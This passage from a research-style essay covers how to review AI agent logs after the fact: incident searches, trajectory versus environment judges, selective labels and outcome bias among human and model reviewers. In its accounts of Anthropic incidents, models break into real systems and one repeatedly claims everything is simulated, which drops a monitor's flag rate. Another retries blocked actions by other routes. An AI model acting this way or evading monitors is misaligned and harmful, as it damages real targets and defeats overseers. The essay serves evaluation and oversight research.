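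The July review did not cover this run because, Anthropic says, its search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. SecurityWeek also describes them as a separate batch. The failure therefore occurred when Anthropic was choosing which runs to examine, before anyone judged this one.

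Anthropic describes the July tool only as an "agentic search", meaning a search by AI agents, and doesn't name the model behind it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran another search, starting with about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude then reviewed these, but Anthropic doesn't say which version. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

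Finding four known incidents is a modest test of the search, because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The initial scan could also have missed a harmful run among the 472 million it discarded. Even if Anthropic had read a random 10,000 of the discarded transcripts and found nothing, the harm rate among them could still have been about 0.03%, or some 140,000 harmful transcripts. For events this rare, a developer has little choice but to rely on a filter and try to make it broad enough.

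METR's independent investigation could settle some of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's own report. A November publication about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

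Until METR reports, the labels for the models' conduct come from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify its experimental results, and says it could not check all of the classifications by hand.

### What better evidence adds

The Anthropic case mixes greater ability, more time and new information, so it can't show how much each contributes. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* isolates the effect of evidence. It gives the same judge model the same definition of harm and varies only what the judge can inspect. One version reads only the trajectory. Another can't see the trajectory but can use read-only tools to inspect the environment the agent left behind. A third has both the trajectory and the tools.

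The researchers could confirm harms by direct inspection in the two environments described earlier. A third set of runs, from the OS-Harm benchmark, came with labels from human annotators, and combining the judges' verdicts helped less on those runs.

| Judge | Harmful runs found (of 61) | Harmless runs flagged (of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the trajectory | 41 (67%) | 6 (7%) |
| Inspects the environment | 39 (64%) | 14 (16%) |

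The trajectory judge agreed with the human labels on 82% of these runs and the environment judge on 76%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it raised the share of harms found to 77%, but also flagged between 14 and 20 of the harmless runs. However, the human annotators labeled the runs from the trajectories, so they could have labeled a run harmless when the agent caused damage that appeared only in the environment. If the environment judge correctly flagged such a run, that would have counted as a false alarm. These figures may therefore understate the environment judge's accuracy.

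The judges missed different things. In one run, the trajectory judge missed an agent replacing a user's saved payment card with a decoy, which the trajectory recorded as an ordinary write. The environment judge missed harms that left no trace, such as obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a document. It also missed a keystroke logger that had not yet produced anything when the judge looked, and a deletion that it could not distinguish from a file that had never existed. Similarly, in the database example, a judge that inspects the database a year later will not find the consent forms, but it needs a backup or an inventory to know that they were ever there.

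A single judge with access to both the trajectory and the environment missed more harm than the judge that could inspect only the environment. Seeing the trajectory seems to have made it less thorough. On the 150 OS-Harm runs that both versions judged, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge without the trajectory. A developer who can run two reviews should probably keep them separate and combine the verdicts afterwards.

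A trajectory can also mislead a judge because the agent under review wrote part of it, and the instructions in it may describe a harmful action as routine. A small experiment held the agent's commands and their effects constant and changed the wording around them. When the added wording presented the task as authorized, the trajectory judge's detections fell from four out of six to one out of six, while the environment judge caught all six in both cases. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but Anthropic found a much larger effect in the Mythos 5 incident. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, where the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

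Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The commands and their results alone did not trigger the monitor. A developer could use one judge that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, for the same reason it helps to keep the trajectory and environment judges separate.

### What greater ability adds

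A more capable judge may understand a long trajectory better even with no extra evidence. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models audit completed runs for failures that no attacker caused. In one example, an agent rescheduling a meeting fails to confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. The benchmark has 596 trajectories, 430 risky and 166 safe, with an average length of 24 steps.

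Models were much better at recognizing a risky run than at finding the risky steps in it. Several scored above 80 out of 100 at classifying runs as risky or safe. This score is F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, averaged over the two classes. Calling every run risky would score about 43. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 on that task but 45.9 when it also had to locate the risky steps and assign each to one of five broad types of failure. With twelve narrower types it scored 36.1, and no model reached 37.

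Those localization scores were fairly generous, since an answer counted if it fell within three steps of the right one. That window covers up to seven steps, more than a quarter of an average run. The difficulty of locating errors is a serious problem for scoring old predictions, because the evaluator under test may have rated each of an agent's 24 actions separately, and a verdict that the whole run went wrong doesn't identify which rating was mistaken. A developer who applies the verdict to every action in the run will count many harmless actions as harmful.

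The benchmark probably makes auditing look easier than it is. A model created most of the risky trajectories by inserting one to three mistakes into safe ones. Three human reviewers then disagreed about 331 of 1,147 candidates, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the disputed cases, where a developer most needs a better judge. The labels also describe risk rather than realized harm, so a good score is better evidence that a model can judge decisions than that it can discover outcomes.

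Anthropic compared nine models more directly by stopping the same incident transcripts just before a harmful step and asking each model whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1, the newest and most capable of the nine, correctly said yes about 65% of the time on the Mythos 5 transcript and 79% on the internal research model transcript. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so between 0% and 22% of the time, which was worse than the older Opus 4.6. The most capable model did best, but performance did not improve steadily from one model to the next. The models were answering as if they had taken the earlier actions themselves, and they might do better as outside reviewers.

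### When the developer reviews only some runs

Reviewing every run is often too expensive. On OS-Harm, the judge that inspects the environment cost about 51 cents per run with GPT-4.1 and less than 4 cents with a DeepSeek model, so 10,000 reviews would cost roughly $5,100 and $360, respectively. Human experts cost far more. Developers therefore tend to review the runs that already look suspicious, which makes the evaluator that flagged them look better than it is.

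Suppose an evaluator flags 200 of 10,000 completed runs as dangerous. The developer has a later judge review all 200, plus a random 98 of the 9,800 unflagged runs.

| | Runs | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 98 | 1 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the evaluator flagged. Among the reviewed runs, it flagged 80 of the 81 harmful ones, for an apparent recall of 99%. But the 98 unflagged runs in the review were sampled from 9,800, so the one harmful run among them represents an estimated 100. By that estimate, the evaluator caught 80 of about 180 harmful runs, a recall of 44%.

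The general method is to weight each reviewed run by one divided by its chance of review. If *z* is 1 for a verdict of harm and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the developer would review that run, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged}} z_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{all reviewed}} z_i/\pi_i}.$$

The same weights correct other measures, including the Brier score. Harm appears in 81 of the 298 reviewed runs, or 27%, but the weighted estimate for all 10,000 runs is 1.8%. If the developer did not account for how the reviewed runs were chosen, an evaluator whose predictions averaged 1.8% would seem to underestimate harm by a factor of 15.

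Weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate very uncertain. With one harmful run in a sample of 98, the 95% confidence interval for the number of harmful runs among the 9,800 is about 3 to 540, so the evaluator's recall could be anywhere from 13% to 96%. If the developer had drawn 98 harmless runs, the estimated recall would have been 100%, even though nearly 300 harmful runs could still have been outside the flagged group. Reviewing 980 unflagged runs and finding ten harmful ones would give the same recall estimate of 44%, with a narrower range of roughly 30% to 60%.

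The estimated recall also depends heavily on whether the judge was right about that one run. If its verdict was a false alarm, the estimate rises from 44% to 100%, whereas changing one verdict among the flagged runs barely changes it. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would wrongly flag about one run in a sample of 98 even if the evaluator had missed nothing.

A developer can use reviews more efficiently by sampling more heavily from unflagged runs that involve deletions or payments, or that the evaluator rated just below its threshold rather than near zero. This works as long as the developer records each run's chance of review and never sets it to zero. In July, Anthropic's search did not cover the transcripts containing the January break-in, so their chance of review was zero, and no weighting of the other 141,006 runs could have accounted for them.

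### Actions that never ran

Blocked actions are harder to assess later than unreviewed ones. Suppose the evaluator in the last example had blocked the 200 suspicious runs before they started. The 80 harmful outcomes would not have occurred, and the developer could not tell how many of the 200 runs would have been harmful. With an estimated 100 harmful runs among those allowed, the evaluator's recall could be anywhere from 0% to 67%, even before allowing for sampling error.

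Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem. One of their examples is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records cannot directly show what detained defendants would have done if released. Estimating this from similar defendants who were released can mislead, because the judge may have detained the others for reasons that aren't in the file.

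Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. It then removes those a predictive model rates as riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If a smaller share of the remaining defendants fail to return than of those the stricter judge released, the model's choices were better at the same level of strictness. The comparison requires that the judges receive similar cases, as they do when a court assigns cases at random.

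A company could create similar variation by randomly assigning agents to guardrails with different thresholds. If one guardrail blocked commands rated above 5% and another blocked those rated above 10%, commands rated between 5% and 10% would run only in the second group. Their outcomes would show whether those ratings were accurate and how much harm the stricter guardrail prevented. With a single threshold, no command rated above it runs, so the company can't observe what those commands would have done. The company would still learn nothing about commands rated above 10%, and it should not allow a command that might destroy irreplaceable records just to collect a label.

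The Anthropic incidents are an unusual source of such labels because the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The actions ran and caused harm, so Anthropic could test what those safeguards would have blocked. A filter that screens agents' actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic's separate classifiers for cyber misuse would have stopped all three incidents, largely because they react to any computer-attack exercise. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the instructions, long before any model reached the internet. The classifiers caught these known intrusions, but tests on three harmful incidents can't measure how much harmless work they would also stop.

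Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's run from a point where the filter would have blocked an action, the model often tried a similar action by another route, while Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real target. The harm a block prevents therefore depends on the agent as well as the blocked command, so removing that command from the old log would misestimate that harm.

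A later judge can still give a blocked action a decision label. If the judge instead estimates whether the action would have caused harm, that estimate is another forecast, and the developer should not score the evaluator against it as if it were an observed outcome. Running the command in an isolated copy of the environment can supply some of the missing evidence. For the database command, the copy would show which rows disappeared, but not whether a regulator would later ask for them.

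## How knowing the outcome changes human verdicts

When an action ran, the reviewer who labels the decision often knows what followed, and experiments since the 1970s have found that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. A blocked action has no outcome to sway the reviewer. Later information can sway language models too, but psychologists first measured the effect in people.

### Two classic experiments

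Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating the outcome. Each of the four read a different outcome, so most of them were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the account.

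| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four endings each. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an ending rated it as more probable than the uninformed students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This roughly doubled the odds. The same effect would raise a reviewer's estimate of the database command's risk from 3% to nearly 6%. That is above the company's 5% limit, so the reviewer would conclude that a good forecast would have stopped the command. The shift could be even larger, because Fischhoff found the largest increases for the least likely endings.

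The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated that sentence 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. A reviewer who knows about the lost consent forms may likewise treat the one message that mentions them as an obvious warning, although the agent read it as one line among hundreds.

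In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others knew. Judging what others knew is closer to a log reviewer's task.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Fischhoff's figures are therefore a rough guide to how far a reviewer's estimate might move.

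Baron and Hershey gave people the true odds, which nobody knew in Fischhoff's experiments, and asked about the quality of the decision instead. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical cases, including the bypass operation with its 8% death rate. The students judged the same decisions with good and bad results, and gave higher ratings after good results even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. For the bypass operation, the difference was 0.53 standard deviations when a physician made the decision and 0.21 when the patient did, but with only 20 students, the second difference could have been due to chance.

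*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two results or try to keep their ratings consistent. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the death rate and the result before continuing. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

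| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, but they come from a single scenario. On average, participants still approved of the operation when it failed, but much less strongly. Every version stated a result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

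Most participants thought the outcome should count in evaluating the decision. Only 44 said it should not, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). When the operation had succeeded, participants were also slightly more inclined to say that most people would have chosen it. This is a problem for any reviewer who labels an agent's decision by asking what a competent operator would have done, because knowing the outcome may also change the reviewer's answer.

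### Doctors and safety experts as reviewers

Doctors who assess how a colleague handled a case do work much like reviewing an AI's logs. They read a record of what the colleague observed and did, and they often know what happened to the patient.

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam to grade six invented cases. In one case, a trainee assumes that a patient's shortness of breath is caused by pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case has two versions that differ only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovers or gets worse because there was a clot. Each supervisor graded three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

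The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Dutch schools and universities treat 6 as the lowest passing grade, so the outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors' written comments gave little sign of this. Supervisors made more criticisms after bad outcomes (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80), but about 97% of all their feedback concerned the trainee's diagnostic process. A developer who collected such comments about an agent would see a list of procedural faults and could not tell that the list would have been shorter if the result had been luckier.

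*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) added a group that never learned the outcome. In the study, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. The researchers had set the quality of care in advance, and for each case they randomly assigned each doctor to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The table shows the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

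| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | Outcome withheld | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the doctors did not know the outcome, their approval closely followed the intended quality of care. When they did know it, good care that ended badly received about as much approval (44%) as below-average care that ended well (43%). A good outcome also tripled approval of poor care, so outcome bias can lead people to excuse a reckless decision as well as condemn a careful one. In the fourth case, which involved excellent care for a headache, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest this was because every doctor recognized that the bad result was rare.

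The same doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 14.9% when they did not know the outcome and 32.4% when they knew it was bad. Hindsight bias and outcome bias appeared together in three of the four cases. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings of care.

There is less evidence about people who investigate incidents for a living. For *Investigators are human too* (2025), Lea, Budworth and colleagues recruited 212 people through social media, 41 of them experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three hospital incidents and the investigation findings. The events and findings stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death.

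Participants held the staff somewhat more responsible when the patient died (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when there was little or no harm (2.99). Their ratings of how avoidable the incident had been did not change. The share of experts who recommended a punitive measure rose from 15% to 24%, but this was an increase from only six people to ten.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without removing it. The experts blamed staff less overall, but that doesn't show that the outcome affected them less. The share recommending punishment rose from 25% to 34% among members of the public, about the same increase as among the experts.

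The outcome also affected how important an investigation seemed, with ratings rising from 4.09 out of 5 after little or no harm to 4.73 after a death. A developer with limited time will probably also send the worst outcomes to reviewers. Suppose the reviewers judged an agent's good decisions as the Dutch doctors judged the abdominal pain case. They would call 16% of those decisions inadequate if they did not know the outcomes, but 56% if they saw only decisions they knew had ended badly, so a guardrail that correctly allowed those decisions would appear wrong more than half the time.

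### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

A reviewer who can't see what the agent knew can fairly treat harm as a sign of a bad decision, and it can be a strong one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions, and 200 of the decisions are reckless. Harm follows 30% of the reckless decisions and 2% of the careful ones. There are then 60 harmful deletions from reckless decisions and 16 from careful ones. If a reviewer knows only that a deletion caused harm, the chance that the decision was reckless is 60 out of 76. With *R* for a reckless decision and *H* for harm,

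$$P(R \mid H) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.060}{0.076} \approx 79\%.$$

The harm has raised the probability of recklessness from 20% to 79%, and the reviewer has made no mistake.

The log may show directly something for which the harm was only indirect evidence. Suppose the risk depends entirely on whether the agent checks for other copies before it deletes anything. The agent skips this check in 90% of its reckless decisions and 6% of its careful ones. A third of unchecked deletions cause harm, and checked deletions never do. The harm rates are then the same as before, 30% for reckless decisions and 2% for careful ones.

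| | All deletions | Check skipped | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless decisions | 200 | 180 | 60 |
| Careful decisions | 800 | 48 | 16 |
| Share that were reckless | 20% | 79% | 79% |

A reviewer who sees in the log that the agent skipped the check should already put the chance of recklessness at 79%. Learning that harm followed should not change this figure, because skipping the check is equally likely to cause harm whether the decision was careful or reckless. A reviewer who treats the harm as new evidence will multiply the odds by 15 (30% divided by 2%) and arrive at 98%, because they have counted the skipped check twice, once from the log and once from the harm.

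The general condition is that the outcome says nothing more about the decision once the log contains everything that links recklessness to harm:

$$P(R \mid \text{log}, H) = P(R \mid \text{log}).$$

Real logs rarely meet this condition fully. The agent's reasoning may be missing, or the reviewer may not know what a database query would have returned if the agent had run it. In those cases the outcome still provides some evidence, but it usually deserves less weight than it would without the log.

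The people in Baron and Hershey's experiments had little reason to use the outcome, because they knew as much as the decision maker did. The Dutch doctors had more reason, because a short written case leaves out much of what a doctor would notice at the bedside. They may also have learned something from the outcome about how often such cases end badly. Fischhoff makes a similar allowance for his students. A judge who knew of four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could reasonably raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50% after hearing of another one.

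However, the shift among the doctors looks too large for that. One bad outcome should raise an estimate from 14.9% to 32.4% only if the original estimate was based on about four earlier patients, but the doctors had an average of nearly 14 years of clinical experience.

### Inferring negligence from the result

People may infer carelessness from a bad result even when they already know what the person did. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested this with a story about a man named Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs, takes a gun or a baseball bat and kills the person he finds in his daughter's bedroom. Garmess has the same information in both versions of the story, but in one the victim is a burglar and in the other he is the daughter's boyfriend, who has come to collect her things.

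In the first experiment, 300 participants rated Garmess on scales from 0 to 10. They assigned 2.0 points more punishment when the victim was the boyfriend. Nobes and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, and attributed about 1.7 of the 2.0 points to participants' belief that Garmess had been more negligent. Perceived negligence also accounted for nearly all of the increase in how wrong they judged his action and more than all of the increase in blame.

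The second experiment, with 241 participants, made the two outcomes differ more by having the burglar escape unharmed in one of them. Perceived negligence again explained much of the outcome's effect on blame and wrongness. But punishment now also depended directly on the outcome, because most participants punished Garmess severely only if they thought he had been negligent and someone had died. Nobes and colleagues also added versions in which Garmess was unarmed and called out, startling the visitor, who fell down the stairs. In these versions, participants rated Garmess about the same whether the visitor died or got away.

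In these experiments, the outcome therefore affected blame largely by changing how negligent participants thought the person had been. In the second experiment, the average negligence rating was 3.41 when the burglar escaped and 5.45 when the boyfriend died. Labeling an AI agent's decision also involves judging negligence, so asking reviewers whether the agent was careless, instead of how much blame it deserves, would not keep the outcome from influencing their answers.

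Researchers disagree about whether people are wrong to revise their judgments of negligence after learning the outcome. Kneer and colleagues attribute the change to hindsight bias, because people who learn of a bad outcome also rate it as more probable. Nobes and colleagues think the change may be reasonable, because most readers assume, as Garmess does, that the intruder is a burglar, and only the boyfriend's death makes them realize that Garmess should have considered other possibilities. A third explanation is that people first decide to blame someone and then rate the negligence to match. The mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it relies on correlations between ratings. Nobes and colleagues consider it less likely, partly because giving Garmess a more dangerous weapon raised the negligence ratings whatever the outcome.

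If Nobes and colleagues are right, knowing the outcome is useful because it reminds the reviewer of a risk. A developer can give the same reminder without revealing the outcome. Once the company has learned about the consent forms, it can ask the reviewers of every deletion whether the table might have held the only copies of something. It should include deletions that ended well, so that the question doesn't reveal the result.

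### Remedies for human reviewers

Withholding the outcome is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. Among the Dutch doctors, approval of good care was 84% when the outcome was withheld, compared with 44% after a bad outcome. Approval of poor care was 8% when the outcome was withheld, compared with 24% after a good outcome. Lea and colleagues recommend testing this kind of blinding in incident investigations.

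Withholding the outcome from reviewers is harder in practice than in an experiment. The developer has to cut off the log at the action under review, because the next few lines may reveal the outcome through an error message or a complaint. Reviewers can also guess the outcome if they know the company reviews only disasters, so the developer should mix in cases that ended well. Where the log is incomplete, withholding the outcome also deprives reviewers of evidence they could fairly have used.

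Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is much easier but doesn't work reliably. The instruction failed in Fischhoff's second experiment and again in Chen and colleagues' replication, which had a much larger sample. In the bypass study, the 44 participants who believed, without being instructed, that outcomes should not count still showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. A warning about outcome bias may persuade reviewers to adopt the right principle without enabling them to follow it. Lea and colleagues cite an earlier list of common fallacies that includes the belief that being aware of a bias is enough to overcome it.

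Asking reviewers to reflect on their reasons has also failed to reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. After writing their feedback, the supervisors in Rotterdam graded each trainee again without referring to their first grade, and the grades did not change significantly. The feedback was more negative after bad outcomes, so reconsidering the case in light of it may have reinforced the first judgment.

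Showing reviewers more than one possible outcome is more promising. According to Nobes and colleagues, Kneer and others substantially reduced the effect of the outcome on ratings of probability, negligence and blame in experiments that presented both a harmful and a harmless ending. Asking people to consider how events might have gone differently and giving them an expert's estimate of the risk also helped. The improvement was smaller for punishment.

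Baron and Hershey's original experiment is weak evidence for the same remedy. Their students saw both outcomes, and the effect for the bypass operation was at most about half as large as in the replication, where each person saw only one. But the two studies differed in other ways, and the standard deviations they used are not directly comparable. Some of Baron and Hershey's students also said they gave matching ratings because they remembered their earlier answer. That makes the ratings consistent, but the first one may already have been biased, so a reviewer should consider the alternative outcomes before giving any rating.

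A log reviewer could write down two or three ways the action might have turned out and how likely each seemed from the log. If the developer also supplies an expert's estimate of the risk, that estimate should not come from the evaluator being tested.

The most thorough arrangement uses a separate panel for each of the two labels. One panel reads the log up to the action and decides whether the risk was acceptable. The other reads the rest of the log and any later correspondence, and decides whether harm occurred. The first panel's verdicts can also serve as trusted labels for checking cheaper judges. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, because the experiments withheld the outcome but did not compare one panel with two.

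A developer with too few reviewers for two panels could have the same people answer in stages, recording their verdict on the decision before they learn the outcome. When they give their reasons also matters. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors a psychiatric case and revealed the ending halfway through the discussion. The doctors kept the treatment plans they already favored but reinterpreted the case. After hearing of a homicide, they tended to emphasize passages about danger to others that had received less attention before. These results are preliminary and come from ten participants, but they resemble what Fischhoff found when he asked students which facts were relevant. If reviewers give their reasons only after learning the outcome, their explanation may be distorted even if their verdict is sound.

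A company can also measure outcome bias among its own reviewers by copying the Dutch design. It would give them the same set of decisions, reveal the outcomes to a random half of them, and compare the two groups' verdicts. If the true gap were as large as 84% versus 44%, about 22 independent verdicts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A gap of ten percentage points would require about 260 in each group, so a small trial that found no difference would not show that the reviewers were unbiased.

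## How later information changes the verdicts of model judges

Language models can show hindsight bias too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on pairs of nearly identical business decisions, in which one version contained something meant to trigger a bias. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, and a model that answers at random averages about zero. For hindsight bias, all 20 models scored above zero, from 0.12 to 0.53, with an average of 0.33. In the most common form of the metric, a score of 0.33 is the difference between answering 40% and answering 60%. The models are now old and the scenarios were short, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would judge a long log.

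Later information can reach a model judge in three ways. The judge may read the rest of the trajectory, its prompt may include an incident report or someone else's verdict, or its training data may have covered the event. A developer can cut a trajectory short or edit a prompt, but can't easily remove a fact from a model's weights.

### The rest of the trajectory

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, measured how a judge's score for each step changes as it receives more of what followed. They used 167 successful runs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. The judge was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability or a choice instead of written text. JEV scored each of the 2,849 actions in these runs from 0 to 1 on whether it had helped achieve the goal. It first received the record only up to the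 action. The researchers then added the action's immediate result, then a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining run.

When the actions within each run were ranked by score, they moved an average of 1.95 places from their original ranks with the immediate result visible, and 3.30 places with the whole run visible. The runs averaged 17 actions, and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each by about 5.7 places on average, so the later steps changed the ranking considerably.

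A change in rank doesn't show that the new ranking is better, but Liu and colleagues argue that it often was, because the later steps helped JEV identify how one action depended on another. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back.

| Action | Record up to the action | Immediate result added | Whole run |
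|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

JEV first scored the useless step high and the necessary ones low. Its scores improved considerably when it had the whole run, but it still rated putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave.

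The instructions already said that the mug had to be hot, so JEV could have gotten this right without seeing what happened later. Hindsight made up for a weakness in the judge and revealed nothing that the agent couldn't have known. In the database example, however, no agent could have read the regulator's letter before deleting the table. The mug example is therefore a reason to show a weak judge more of the run, but it doesn't show that learning about the letter would improve a decision label.

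The successful endings could also have raised the scores. At points where the agent could choose between a necessary step and a tempting shortcut, JEV's average score for the chosen action rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it saw the whole run. To test whether the judge was simply crediting every step for the ending, Liu and colleagues compared the judge's answers to two questions on 462 runs, showing it the whole run for both.

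| Question | Actions that completed a subgoal | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

When asked whether the task would succeed, JEV gave useful and useless actions nearly the same score, because every action in a run leads to the same outcome. A judge that reads a complete log and is asked "Will this action lead to harm?" may likewise answer yes for every action if the run ended in harm. Asking what each action contributed distinguishes the actions better.

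A training experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores to help train a small model on the same kind of chores, then measured how many tasks it completed. Training on task results alone gave a completion rate of 72.8%, according to an earlier paper. Adding scores that JEV gave after seeing the whole run raised the rate to 82.9% when JEV judged each action's contribution, but lowered it to 69.3% when JEV judged whether the task would succeed. When JEV saw only the record up to the action, the rate was 78% to 79% with either question. The simulation determined which tasks succeeded, so the gain doesn't depend on trusting the judge. But the gain is in completing chores, and a judge that is good at crediting useful steps may not be good at recognizing reckless ones.

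These comparisons also don't hold an action constant and change only the ending, which is how psychologists measured outcome bias in doctors. A developer could do this by giving fresh copies of a judge the same log with a harmful ending, a harmless ending or no ending. If the log already contains everything relevant to the decision, the three groups should give the same decision labels. The developer should report the effect of each ending separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. For example, if the judge labels an action reckless 30% of the time with no ending, 50% with a harmful ending and 10% with a harmless one, the average over equal numbers of both endings is still 30%.

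### Faults that leave the result unchanged

A judge that relies on the result can also miss a careless decision that ended well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk and made 300 faulty runs, each by adding one fault to a correct run. In 200 of them, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

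When a judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial success, but the judge had no way to detect the faults, because it was reading exactly the same text as in the correct runs. It also flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

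$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

For these faults, Δ was zero. When the same model read the whole log and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones, for a Δ of 1. When it read the whole log but was told to judge only the reply, Δ was 0.69, so the judge needed to see the steps but did better when it was also told to check them.

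Checking the steps did not make the judge good at checking the reply. Mohammadi also added one of four invented promises to some replies. The step-checking judge caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A developer who needs both labels should probably ask for them in separate reviews. Mohammadi planted the faults and used small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models or to real agents' mistakes.

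### Systems that use hindsight on purpose

Some systems deliberately show the judge later events. A guardrail that must warn early can learn from cases where routine steps led to trouble, but someone has to find those steps by working backward.

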